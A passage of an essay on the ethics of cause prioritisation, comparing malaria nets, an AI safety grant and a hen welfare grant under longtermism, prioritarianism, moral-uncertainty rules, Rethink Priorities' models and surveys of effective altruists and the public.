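In an emergency, people often have to set aside what they would normally be entitled to do. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use this idea to turn a claim about what would be best into a claim about duty. They argue that we ought to choose an option close to the best one if a great deal is at stake, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way, and the personal sacrifice is fairly small. They think decisions about where to donate meet all three conditions, so donors ought to give to whatever is close to best for the far future. They note that their principle closely resembles Singer's.

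The conditions limit the principle. Greaves and MacAskill allow that some acts might be wrong whatever the stakes. They don't think the good long-term effects of the French Revolution would justify the guillotine, because serious prohibitions are very hard to override and France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. An AI company therefore can't use their argument to justify endangering everyone for the sake of a wonderful future. Imposing a grave risk on people without their consent is plausibly a serious wrong, and slower development might achieve most of the same benefits.

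Someone who believes the rich owe the poor compensation can also deny that the donor's choice meets the second condition. If the money is owed to people in poor countries, spending it on AI safety violates their rights. A debtor can sometimes delay repayment to deal with an emergency, especially one that also threatens the creditor, as extinction would, but a creditor who will die of malaria next year can't wait.

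Mogensen argues against the principle itself. In Scanlon's World Cup example, leaving the technician where he is may lead to the better outcome if enough people are watching, yet we ought to free him. So it can be wrong to choose the better outcome, however much better it is. Heikkinen bases his objection on the same kind of case, but Mogensen thinks the deeper problem for longtermism is that our choices determine who will exist.

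In Mogensen's version of the case, Hiroko can conceive now and have a blind child, or wait a year and have a different, sighted child with a better life. Mogensen agrees that it would be better to wait but, like Boonin, doubts that she has a duty to do so. It would be permissible to have the blind child rather than none if she could only conceive now, and it would also be permissible to have no child rather than a sighted one. Anyone who thinks she must still choose the sighted child over the blind one needs to explain why.

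Higher stakes don't seem to create a duty. If Hiroko may make this choice once, she may make it every time she faces it, and the total loss of wellbeing grows without limit. Mogensen therefore thinks there may be no duty to replace the people of the far future with happier ones, even though it would be vastly better. His argument doesn't affect the 82,000 expected lives that the AI grant saves among people alive today, so there could still be a duty to make the grant for their sake.

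Greaves and MacAskill answer this kind of argument with the example of climate change. Most of the damage will fall on people who aren't born yet, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If we have no duties in such cases, governments may have no obligation based on people's welfare to prevent the damage, which Greaves and MacAskill think is clearly false. Mogensen's supporters could say that governments must act for the sake of people already alive, but that would justify much less action than most people think is needed.

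The philosopher Charlotte Unruh rejects a general duty to do the most good. She thinks people should help others often enough but may choose whom to help, so a donor may make any of the three example grants. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this gives people too much freedom. Suppose your finger is resting on a button that will send a robot lifeguard to save someone who is drowning. Refusing to press it because your chosen cause is music would be indecent. If another button supports the arts and you can press only one, some people might think you may choose the arts. Almost nobody would think so if the first button prevented a genocide.

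The post also argues that good people want to act well and don't stop at what duty requires. Unruh's view permits a donor to buy nets, but it doesn't help her choose between the grants if she wants to do more than the minimum.

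## Extra weight for the worse off

A donor who wants to do more than duty requires still has to decide whether a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. Prioritarians think it does. They give a child with malaria priority because her life will otherwise be short and hard, even if nobody has wronged her. The claim that the rich owe the poor compensation, by contrast, depends on a past wrong.

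### Priority and equality

In the standard version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), prioritarians measure each person's wellbeing over a lifetime, apply a function that rises more and more slowly, and add up the results. Utilitarians add up the wellbeing itself. In the usual formula, an extra unit of wellbeing for someone at lifetime level w counts in proportion to

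1 / wᵞ.

The power γ (gamma) sets how much priority the worse off get. If it is 0, everyone's benefits count equally. If it is 1, a unit of benefit counts twice as much for someone half as well off, and if it is 2, four times as much.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a parent choosing between a city, where a seriously ill child would get treatment, and a suburb, where a healthy child would be happier. Parfit gave the ill child a score of 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb, and the healthy child 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30. With the formula above, the city ranks higher only if γ is more than about 1.9, so a mild prioritarian would choose the suburb.

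Egalitarians can also favour the city, but because it narrows the gap between the children, and they think inequality is bad in itself. Parfit explained the difference by comparing the badly off to people at high altitude, who struggle to breathe and would struggle just as much if nobody lived lower down. Prioritarians likewise give people extra weight because they are badly off, whether or not anyone else is better off. Parfit also objected that if inequality is bad in itself, a misfortune that reduces the rich to the level of the poor improves the world in one respect, even though it helps nobody. Most egalitarians can reply that it still makes the world worse overall, because they also care about total wellbeing.

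Egalitarianism and prioritarianism often rank outcomes identically. They differ when people whom a choice doesn't affect are much richer or poorer than those it does. Larry Temkin, an egalitarian, imagines space travellers who can steer a mineral-rich asteroid towards a planet. He thinks they should sacrifice more to do this when everyone else in the universe is better off than the planet's people than when everyone else is worse off, even if the planet's people have the same lives in both cases. Prioritarians think the welfare of people on other planets makes no difference to how much the travellers should sacrifice.

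### The weight that puts nets ahead

If only people alive today count, the AI grant saves 4.1 times as many lives as the nets. If every saved life is an equally large benefit, the nets rank higher when the people they save get more than 4.1 times the weight of the people the AI grant saves.

| Wellbeing of net recipients compared with other people's | Weight if γ is 1 | Weight if γ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
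| Half | 2 (AI ahead) | 4 (AI just ahead) |
| A third | 3 (AI ahead) | 9 (nets ahead) |
| A fifth | 5 (nets ahead) | 25 (nets ahead) |

However, extinction would also kill the worst off. Suppose a tenth of humanity is as badly off as the net recipients and everyone else is at the same, higher level. Some of the people the AI grant saves would then get extra weight too, and the nets would rank above the AI grant only if that weight were more than about 6.3. If more than about 24% of humanity were as badly off as the net recipients, no weight would be enough, because the AI grant would save more of the worst off in expectation than the nets do. In the pessimistic variant, the nets lead without any extra weight, and adding it usually widens their lead.

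The table also assumes that a poor child benefits as much from having her life saved as anyone else would. If each year of her life contains half as much wellbeing, she gains half as much by living longer. If γ is 1, this exactly cancels her extra weight, so poverty strengthens the case for nets only if γ is above 1.

The hen grant is harder to rank. The encyclopedia entry covers only humans and calls the extension to animals an important topic for future research. A hen's whole life probably contains so little wellbeing that the formula would give her an enormous weight. The formula also gives no sensible answer for lives that are worse than nothing, as a caged hen's may be.

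### Dying young as a way of being badly off

A child who dies of malaria at two has one of the worst possible lives measured by lifetime wellbeing, even if her family is well off. Her early death may therefore give her more priority than poverty would. But whether her early death counts depends on whether we judge how badly off people are ex ante, by their prospects, or ex post, by how their lives turn out. Contractualists are divided over the same choice.

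Ex ante prioritarians weight each person by their expected lifetime wellbeing. A bed net lowers a child's risk of death by only 1 in 2,000, so her life expectancy is nearly normal with or without it, and she gets little extra weight. Ex post prioritarians weight people by how their lives actually turn out, so they give a lot of extra weight to the children who would have died at two.

The table below compares the grants under both versions. It assumes that a saved child lives to 62 instead of dying at two, that everyone else would live to 80, that people's ages are spread evenly up to 80, and that every year of life is equally good. I count anyone who has had less than two years of life as having had two, because the formula gives infinite weight to a life of zero length.

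| γ | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI ahead by 2.7 to 1 | AI ahead by 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | AI ahead by 2.4 to 1 | AI ahead by 1.9 to 1 |
| 1 | AI ahead by 2.1 to 1 | AI ahead by 1.2 to 1 |
| 2 | AI ahead by 1.6 to 1 | Nets ahead by 2.6 to 1 |

Each version of prioritarianism has an awkward consequence. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve describe a patient, Anandi, who has an equal chance of developing a severe or a slight impairment. She must choose a treatment before she knows which it will be. One treatment would leave her well-being at 4 if the impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight. The other would leave it at 2 or 10, which is better on average. No one else is affected, so it seems she should choose the second treatment, but an ex post prioritarian who uses the square root of well-being must prefer the first. Some prioritarians answer that priority applies only to conflicts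 between people.

Ex ante prioritarians avoid this problem but face another. Suppose a coin toss will leave one of two people with a wellbeing of 80 and the other with 20. Ex ante prioritarians consider this as good as giving each person 50 for certain, even though they think the unequal result is worse whichever way the coin lands.

### Richer generations

Giving priority to the worse off can also reduce the weight given to people in the far future, who may be much richer than we are. In an earlier hypothetical example, AI governance work improves 100 million future lives in expectation, 5,000 times as many as the nets save. If the future people are ten times as well off as the net recipients and γ is 2, each improvement counts for a hundredth as much and the ratio falls to 50 to 1. At that γ, the nets do as much weighted good only if the future people are about 70 times as well off.

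The discount disappears if AI makes the future worse. People living under a cruel AI-backed dictatorship might be worse off than anyone today, so a prioritarian would give more weight to preventing their misery than to making a rich civilisation richer.

In *Future Generations* (2009), the legal scholar Matthew Adler applied prioritarianism to future people. He thinks this is straightforward as long as the same people will exist whatever we choose and their number is finite. A benefit then counts according to how well off the recipient is, whatever its date. Neither the AI grant nor the governance work fits this case, because the grant affects whether future people exist at all and the governance work would change who is born.

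### Populations of different sizes

Simple prioritarians, like people who hold the total view, can prefer an enormous number of lives barely worth living to a small number of wonderful ones. Prioritarians can do so even when the larger population has less total wellbeing. For example, if each life's score is the square root of its wellbeing, 10 billion people at 100 score 100 billion, while 101 billion people at 1 score 101 billion with about a tenth of the total wellbeing.

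Giving stronger priority to the worse off creates the opposite problem. If γ is 2, the function that matches the formula is −1/w, so every happy life has a negative score and adding one counts as making the world worse. Brown (2007) argues in *Prioritarianism for variable populations* that the simplest form of prioritarianism is untenable when the number of people can change, though he thinks several revised forms are more promising.

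Adler discusses one possible revision, which sets a critical level and counts an added life as a gain only if it is above that level. If g is the function and l is the critical level, an added life at wellbeing w is worth g(w) − g(l). Suppose l equals ten good years and γ is 2. Saving a child from death at two then counts for about 5.5 times as much as adding someone who lives 80 good years. The AI grant adds a billion such lives in expectation, so it still beats the nets by about 9,000 to 1. Making future lives ten times better barely changes this ratio, because the function is nearly flat at that level of wellbeing.

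The critical level matters much more. If it is 80 good years, the added lives contribute nothing, and if it is higher, each of them counts as a loss.

Other prioritarians use the average score instead of the total. Humanity's survival is then good only if future people will be better off than the people who have already lived. Parfit complained that a view like this makes research on ancient Egypt relevant to whether we should have children. He thought prioritarians need separate principles for choices that affect who exists.

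Adler returns to the problem in *Narrowly Person-Affecting Axiology* (2024), which reconsiders narrow person-affecting views. For prioritarians who accept such a view, the value of the AI grant's billion future lives depends on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing, which philosophers dispute.

### Extinction and inequality

Extinction would end inequality, so egalitarians, who think inequality is bad, seem to have a reason to welcome it. But the effect on total wellbeing would normally be a far stronger reason against it.

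In *Positive Egalitarianism Reconsidered*, Arrhenius and Mosquera compare two ways of valuing equality. Negative egalitarians, who hold the more common view, count each pair of unequal people as bad and give equal pairs no value. Positive egalitarians also count each equal pair as good. Suppose that in some future, half the population is at one level of welfare and half at another. About as many pairs are equal as unequal, so a positive egalitarian who weights them the same finds this future roughly neutral. A negative egalitarian finds it worse as the population grows, because the number of unequal pairs quadruples whenever the population doubles.

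The positive view gives egalitarians a reason to want an equal society to survive, but it gives them less reason to want a realistic future, because hardly any two people are exactly equally well off.

Extinction also wouldn't end inequality between whole lives. If AI killed everyone tomorrow, some people would have lived 80 years and others only two, and nothing could narrow the gap. An egalitarian who compares whole lives therefore has a reason to want today's children to survive, even if extinction would prevent inequality among later generations.

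### Does priority favour earlier superintelligence?

Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that priority for the worse off is a reason to launch superintelligence sooner than his other models suggest. The old and the sick may die during a delay. The poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

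The conflict between age groups is large in Bostrom's model. Suppose the risk of catastrophe falls by a tenth each year. An 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying each year would do best if AI were launched as soon as the risk is below about 37%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has a death rate as low as the one Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so for her another year of safety research is worth the wait at any level of risk.

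Whether priority favours the old depends on how length of life affects how well off someone is. Bostrom considers four answers.

| What makes someone better off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Pulls towards later |
| A longer total life | People whose lives will be short | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
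| Reaching about 70, with little gain after that (the "full cup") | Young people who may not reach 70 | Significantly later |

Bostrom rejects the second answer with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that lets them live to 50, and there is only one dose. Bostrom doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just from having lived less so far. Their claims seem equal, which fits the view that total length of life is what matters. On that measure, he thinks people now aged about 80 in rich countries will have the shortest lives, since younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress.

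The full cup view reverses his conclusion. On this view, living for centuries would add little, so a successful launch is worth less. A failed launch would deprive the young of the share of life that the old have already had.

Bostrom suspects that the full cup view seems plausible because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain, all of which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but a supporter of the view could accept it and still think that a child's claim to reach 70 is stronger.

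A prioritarian can reach a similar conclusion without the full cup view. Bostrom's four answers weight people mainly by how well off they would be without superintelligence, but if a launch kills everyone, children become some of the worst-off people ever. If we apply the formula ex post, with the same ages as before and 1,400 more years of life for everyone if the launch succeeds, launching now beats never launching when the risk is below 97% for γ = 0, 75% for γ = 1, and 20% for γ = 2. Even if a successful launch made everyone immortal, the last figure would rise only to about 21%. Children who die during a delay count just as heavily, but the calculation leaves them out because it assumes that everyone would otherwise live to 80.

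## Choosing when unsure which moral view is right

Ex post prioritarians put the AI grant ahead of the nets if γ is 1 and behind them if γ is 2. A donor who finds both values plausible can't get a ranking from either calculation alone. Most donors are also unsure about larger questions, such as whether creating happy people is a gain and how much a hen matters, and learning more about malaria or AI won't settle these. They need a rule for making one decision from several moral views they partly believe. Philosophers call this problem moral uncertainty, and *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) is a book about it. The choice of rule can change which grant comes first even if the donor's beliefs stay the same.

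### Weighting each view by its probability

The best-known rule, maximising expected choice-worthiness, treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each option, the donor works out how good it would be if each moral view were right, multiplies each value by the probability they give that view, and adds up the results. They then choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose a donor has 90% credence in a view that counts only people alive today and 10% in the total view, and must choose between the nets and the pessimistic AI grant. If only present people count, the nets save 20,000 lives and the AI grant saves 8,200. The nets' advantage is 11,800 lives, or about 10,600 when weighted by the donor's 90% credence. On the total view, the AI grant saves 100 million lives, or 10 million when weighted by the donor's 10% credence. The weighted advantage of the AI grant is therefore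 almost 1,000 times larger, although the donor is 90% sure that the nets are better. The AI grant would still come out ahead if the donor's credence in the total view were only 1 in 8,000.

The estimate of 10 million expected lives assumes 100 trillion future people. With a constant 20% risk of extinction per century, Thorstad's formula gives only 50,000 expected lives for the pessimistic grant, and the donor would need about 28% credence in the total view for AI to come out ahead. Such factual assumptions can matter far more than the credences. According to Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, the future is worth 110 million times more if today's high risk soon falls and value grows with the cube of time than if risk and value both stay constant.

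### Why the total view comes to dominate

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, show that the lopsided result above is part of a general pattern. They compare the total view with the average view, on which a world is as good as the average life in it, with views on which each extra person adds less value than the last, and with two person-affecting views, presentism and necessitarianism.

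In one scenario, the present generation can make itself slightly better off by accepting a small chance of extinction. On the total view, the loss from extinction grows without limit as the possible future population grows. On rival views that favour the gamble, the gain from taking it never exceeds a fixed amount. If the possible future population is large enough, any credence above zero in the total view is therefore enough to reject the gamble. The same reasoning applies when present people could pay to settle other planets.

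Greaves and Ord also test whether real populations are large enough. They assume that humanity will last another million years with 7 billion people born per century, and that everyone alive could cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing. The lower risk saves 700 million future lives in expectation, and the sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so about 1% credence in the total view is enough to favor the sacrifice.

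The stakes are also unlimited on views that set a critical level for added lives, as one revised form of prioritarianism does. A donor with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a critical level of α should act as if they had 50% credence in a critical level of α/5. This usually still favours survival, unless future lives would be mediocre or the donor gives a lot of credence to a very high critical level.

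Suffering-focused views, which aren't on the list of rivals, are a bigger problem for the AI grant. On one such view, it takes 1,000 happy lives to make up for one miserable life. If 1% of future lives are again miserable and extinction leaves nothing behind, the pessimistic grant adds 99 million happy lives and 1 million miserable ones. This is a gain of 98 million on the total view and a loss of 901 million on the suffering-focused view. A donor with 10% credence in the total view should then refuse the grant if they have more than about 1.1% credence in the suffering-focused view. The method favours whichever view has the most at stake, and small credences in different high-stakes views can support opposite choices.

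### The problem of units

The calculations so far assume that saving a present life is worth the same on every view. Some philosophers deny that moral views share any unit of value. Greaves and Ord illustrate this with a choice between four people whose wellbeing averages 50 and 16 people whose wellbeing averages 25. The first population is better by 25 on the average view, and the second is better by 200 on the total view. If we give each view 50% credence, the second population ranks higher. But the average view doesn't fix the size of its unit, and if we multiply all its scores by a million, the first population ranks higher.

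One way to compare the views is to look for something they agree on, such as the value of helping a person who already exists, and use it as the common unit. Another is range normalisation, which rescales each view's scores so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same for every view. A third position is that each person must choose an exchange rate between the views, but no rule determines which one.

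A second donor might be unsure which of three moral views is right. The middle view counts a hen's year out of a cage as a hundredth of a year of human life, so the hen grant is worth 10 million years of human life, or about 167,000 lives of 60 years each.

| View | Credence | Malaria nets | Pessimistic AI grant | Hen grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 30% | 20,000 | 8,200 | 0 |
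| Hens count too, but extra future people don't | 45% | 20,000 | 8,200 | 167,000 |
| Total view, humans only | 25% | 20,000 | 100 million | 0 |

If a life is the common unit, the AI grant scores 25 million, the hen grant 75,000 and the nets 20,000. With range normalisation, the hen grant comes first with 0.45, followed by the AI grant with 0.37 and the nets with 0.33. If the hen grant becomes unavailable, the nets overtake the AI grant, with 0.75 against 0.25. It is hard to see why their order should depend on whether the donor could also have helped hens.

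Greaves and Ord think the total view is fairly likely to dominate real decisions if the views place the same value on helping existing people. They leave open whether it would also dominate under methods like range normalisation, which aim to give each view equal influence.

### Is it fanatical?

A small credence in a view with enormous stakes can determine the method's verdict, which looks like the fanaticism of Pascal's mugging. Greaves and Ord accept that this is sometimes a good reason to reject the verdict. For example, a minute credence that setting cats on fire for fun is wonderful shouldn't govern anyone's behaviour, however wonderful it would be if that view were true.

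They think preventing extinction is closer to buying insurance for a house. They argue that an honest enquirer should probably give the total view at least 1% credence, since every known theory of population has unpleasant implications and few people find it repugnant to prevent extinction. They are less comfortable with the implication that a big enough population of people whose lives are barely above the blended critical level is better than any smaller population of very happy people. But they would rather modify the method for extreme cases than abandon it.

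### Favourite views, votes and bargains

A donor could avoid the problem of units by acting on the view they find most likely. The second donor would then choose the hen grant, despite having 55% credence in views on which hens don't count. The result also depends on how the donor divides up the views. If they split the middle view into two versions, one with hens at a hundredth of the human value and one at a two-hundredth, each might get 22.5% credence. The first view would then be the most likely, and the money would go to nets, even though the donor's moral beliefs hadn't changed.

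A moral parliament gives each moral view imaginary delegates in proportion to the donor's credence in it. If the delegates vote on the grants two at a time, the nets beat the AI grant by 75 to 25 and the hen grant by 55 to 45, although only 30% of the delegates rank the nets first.

Delegates could also bargain. The Nash rule, from game theory, raises the gain on each view to the power of the credence in that view, multiplies the results, and picks the split with the largest product. The table's figures depend on the assumptions that the donor can scale each grant up or down with proportional effects, and that nobody gets any money if the talks fail.

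| Rule | What the second donor funds |
|---|---|
| Expected choice-worthiness, with a life as the unit | AI safety |
| Expected choice-worthiness, with range normalisation | Hens |
| Favourite view | Hens |
| Votes on each pair | Nets |
| Nash bargaining | 42% AI safety, 41% hens, 17% nets |
| Delegates each spend their own share | 45% hens, 30% nets, 25% AI safety |

AI safety does better in the bargain than its 25% of seats would suggest, because money spent on it also helps people alive today. On the first view, a dollar spent on AI safety does 41% as much good as a dollar spent on nets, while on the total view, a dollar spent on nets does almost no good compared with a dollar spent on AI safety.

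### What Rethink Priorities' tools recommend

Rethink Priorities built a Moral Parliament Tool that applies such rules to 19 hypothetical projects. It used the tool to model the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Two-thirds of the delegates in this model were utilitarians, a quarter of them focused on suffering.

The favourite-theory rule put the money into preventing global catastrophes, and expected choice-worthiness split it between shrimp welfare and AI. Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting spread the money across causes but gave surprisingly little to global health, and bargaining spread it most widely.

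The size of a project's effects mattered a lot under some rules. The Cassandra Fund, a hypothetical project that raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed, did badly in a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview. When Rethink Priorities made its effects ten times larger, it won under expected choice-worthiness and Nash bargaining but not under approval voting. Because the team chose the default effect sizes partly to give intuitive rankings, the tool is better at showing what a conclusion depends on than which project is best. Rethink Priorities (2025) released updates for comparing global health charities and for comparing animal species.

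In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a related model to divide donations among eight funds working on global health, animals, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. The accompanying Donor Compass lets people put their own assumptions into the model. The model scores each fund under each worldview, then allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives more.

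At launch, the model could combine worldviews in up to nine ways. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now lists six, and the model averages their results, weighted by the team's credence in each method. This prevents any one method from determining the result alone, but the team must still decide how much weight each method gets.

Other inputs are just as uncertain. Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in how much of the total extinction risk comes from AI, pandemics or nuclear war can shift significant parts of the budget. The model also gives every option a single score, which suits consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. The organisation treats its versions of duty-based theories as rough stand-ins, so objections about consent or compensation carry less weight than their supporters would want. It also discloses grants from some of the organisations whose funds it assesses.

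### Dividing the money among worldviews

Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, divides its money among worldviews according to how credible it finds each one overall, instead of converting everything into one unit. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews, which centre on global health, global catastrophes, scientific progress and animals. They differ in their ideas about evidence as well as their values. The organisation admits that it has no precise formula for dividing the money.

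Coefficient Giving mainly argues that people who disagree about whose welfare counts may have no neutral way to compare their values. It also argues that the best opportunities under any worldview run out, so a very large donor who funds only one will eventually fund weak projects while excellent ones elsewhere go unfunded. Small donors don't have this problem, and Coefficient Giving thinks it can make sense for them to concentrate on one area.

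Splitting the money gives a worse result by any single moral view than spending it all on the cause that view ranks first. If the second donor splits $100 million by credence, the nets save 6,000 lives, hens spend 450 million fewer years in cages, and the AI work saves 25 million expected lives on the total view, a quarter of what it could have saved. Coefficient Giving accepts this kind of loss, and its policy keeps money going to causes that would get nothing if the money were allocated by the total view alone. According to GiveWell, Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million in 2026 for opportunities GiveWell recommends.

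In *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, Davis criticises donors who divide money among causes before comparing specific projects. He calls this the "bucket" problem. A poor project in a favoured cause can then get money that a better project elsewhere needed.

### Shared projects and hidden disagreements

A donor who distrusts all these rules can look for projects that do well on many views. Davis and Wildeford prefer such projects, and suggest that donors who can't find one should spread their money in proportion to the approaches they find reasonable.

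AI risk looks like a good candidate for priority because so many moral views give some reason to care about it. But those views often support different work, and sometimes opposite policies.

| Work on AI | Total view | Only people alive today | Wide person-affecting view | Suffering-focused views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research that causes no delay | Large gain | Gain | Gain | Gain, unless it makes near misses likelier |
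| A long pause in development | Gain if it lowers the risk | Loss if the risk falls too slowly | Gain if it leads to a better future | Gain if it slows an arms race |
| Preventing AI-enabled coups | Gain | Gain | Large gain | Large gain |
| Refuges for survivors | Large gain if they work | Little | Almost none | None, or a loss |
| Protecting digital minds | Gain if there will be many | Almost none | Large gain | Large gain |

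Safety research and coup prevention have the broadest support. A parliament that votes only on whether to fund work on AI could approve $100 million by a large majority and then disagree about refuges, digital minds and pauses. If delegates each spent part of that budget as they liked, one group might lobby for a pause while another lobbied against it. Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model doesn't capture interactions between grants, and the organization thinks this problem may be greatest for AI, where several funders try to influence policy in the same countries. Having delegates vote on specific projects would at least reveal the conflict before the donor paid for both sides.

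## What surveys show about moral beliefs and the ranking of causes

Surveys show how people divide over some of the moral questions that affect the ranking of causes, and whether people who hold a particular view rank causes the way the calculations predict. The most detailed evidence comes from the effective altruism movement, whose members routinely compare causes.

### The 2024 survey of effective altruists

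Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, which has tracked how effective altruists rate causes since 2015. In 2024, about 1,850 people rated causes on a five-step scale from no resources to top priority. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that AI risk and global health received almost equal ratings.

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
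|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | About 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | About 70% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | About 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

Respondents also divided the movement's resources among broad categories, giving on average 36.6% to helping people in the near term, 35.0% to longtermist causes, 24.3% to helping animals in the near term, and 10.0% to anything else. The total exceeds 100% because each average covers only the people who filled in that category. This split is much more even than one would expect from people sure of the total view, which puts the AI grant 50,000 times ahead of the nets.

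People's level of involvement in the movement predicted their answers better than their age, gender, ethnicity or how long ago they joined. Those who called themselves highly or considerably engaged gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to people in the near term. The others gave 29.7% to longtermist causes and 45.8% to people in the near term.

### Which beliefs go with a high rating for AI risk

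Rethink Priorities also asked how far respondents agreed with eight statements. Six bear on the ranking of causes:

- Our effects on the very long-term future matter most when it comes to doing good.
- I am comfortable supporting projects with a low probability of success and a high impact.
- I endorse being roughly neutral about risk, even if that makes it likelier that I achieve nothing.
- Most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings.
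- Ants are more than 10% likely to have good or bad experiences, such as pain.
- Ants are more than 50% likely to have them.

People who agreed with the first four statements tended to rate AI risk higher, and global health and climate change lower. Those who agreed with the statements about ants tended to rate animal welfare higher. The associations for AI were moderate in 2024. In the 2022 round, people's average answer to the first four statements correlated at 0.55 with how strongly they favoured longtermist causes over near-term ones. That accounts for about 30% of the variation, so most of the disagreement about causes came from other sources, including survey noise.

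Ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security had little to do with any of the statements. This is odd if people worry about extinction because of longtermism, since a pandemic or a nuclear war could also end humanity. Perhaps these causes appeal just as much to people who care about those alive now, as Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument would predict. Another explanation for biosecurity is that 47% of respondents gave it the same near-top rating, which leaves less variation for any belief to explain.

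The answers about risk don't fit together well. In 2022, 66% of respondents were comfortable with low-probability, high-impact projects, but only 37% endorsed being neutral about risk and 41% disagreed. Many effective altruists seem to like long shots until someone points out that they will probably achieve nothing. Donors with difference-making risk aversion object to long shots for that reason.

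### Other surveys of the movement

Global poverty and AI risk also received the highest ratings in 2022, when about 3,000 people rated causes. Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes and 13% only to near-term ones. Among the rest, the shares were 26% and 31%, respectively.

A smaller follow-up in the winter of 2023–24 used finer categories. About 600 people gave 29.7% of resources to global health and development, 23.2% to AI risk, 18.7% to farmed animals, 16.0% to other existential risks and 5.1% to wild animals. Global health ranks first, but combining the two existential risk categories puts them first with 39.2%. Combining only the two animal categories puts animals slightly ahead of AI risk. The ranking depends partly on how survey designers divide the causes.

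AE Studio, a company that also does research on AI alignment, got a very different result in 2024. It surveyed about 250 effective altruists who worked on a particular cause, and they rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, although they had expected the movement as a whole to put AI first. About 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and about 45% disagreed.

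The Rethink Priorities team replied that in its own data, people who work at effective altruist organisations rank AI risk and biosecurity highest. The wording may explain part of the gap, because "promising" can describe a small field with room to grow, while the EA Survey asks which causes should get the resources. A person can also believe that the long-run future matters most and still not want a whole movement to focus on it.

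AE Studio put some of the same questions to about 125 alignment researchers. On a standard questionnaire about moral values, they scored lower on compassion and higher on liberty than the effective altruists. Their liberty score was the best predictor of whether they wanted to pause or drastically slow AI development, so moral values may influence which AI policy people support as well as how high they rank the problem.

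### How uniquely bad the public thinks extinction is

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's comparison to ordinary people. Respondents ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. (Parfit's figure was 99%, but recovery is easier to believe in at 80%.) Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference between the first two or the last two was greater. The researchers counted anyone who chose the last two, as Parfit did, as finding extinction uniquely bad.

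Schubert and his co-authors varied the description, and the table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Description | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| With a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
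| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most people don't share Parfit's judgment, but many move towards it when the victims are less vivid or the future is more vivid. Among Americans, though, the sterility and plain versions gave results too close to count as different. The utopia version is hard to interpret because it promised a far happier future but also told people that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some respondents may therefore have been concerned about losing civilisation rather than about unborn people.

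The last column comes from only 71 people, whom the researchers recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk. Their answers differ sharply from the public's. They may have taken up the cause because they already thought extinction uniquely bad, or they may have adopted that view from people they met through it.

In a separate study of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad. The better they expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction was, with a correlation of 0.51. How bad they thought extinction was had a correlation of only 0.22 with the belief that a happy person's existence improves the world. Their judgments of extinction were therefore more closely tied to their expectations about the future than to the moral belief that separates the total view from person-affecting views.

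### Whether the public would put extinction first

The same 183 people thought that reducing the risk of extinction deserved funding more than areas such as education and health care. Later evidence suggests that this depends heavily on how people are asked. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

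The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15%. But they said the chance would have to be 30% and 40% respectively before preventing it became the top priority. The median American also thought the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk. That is between the 8.1% and 15.8% of GDP from Jones's model, and it is a large share for a priority ranked sixth.

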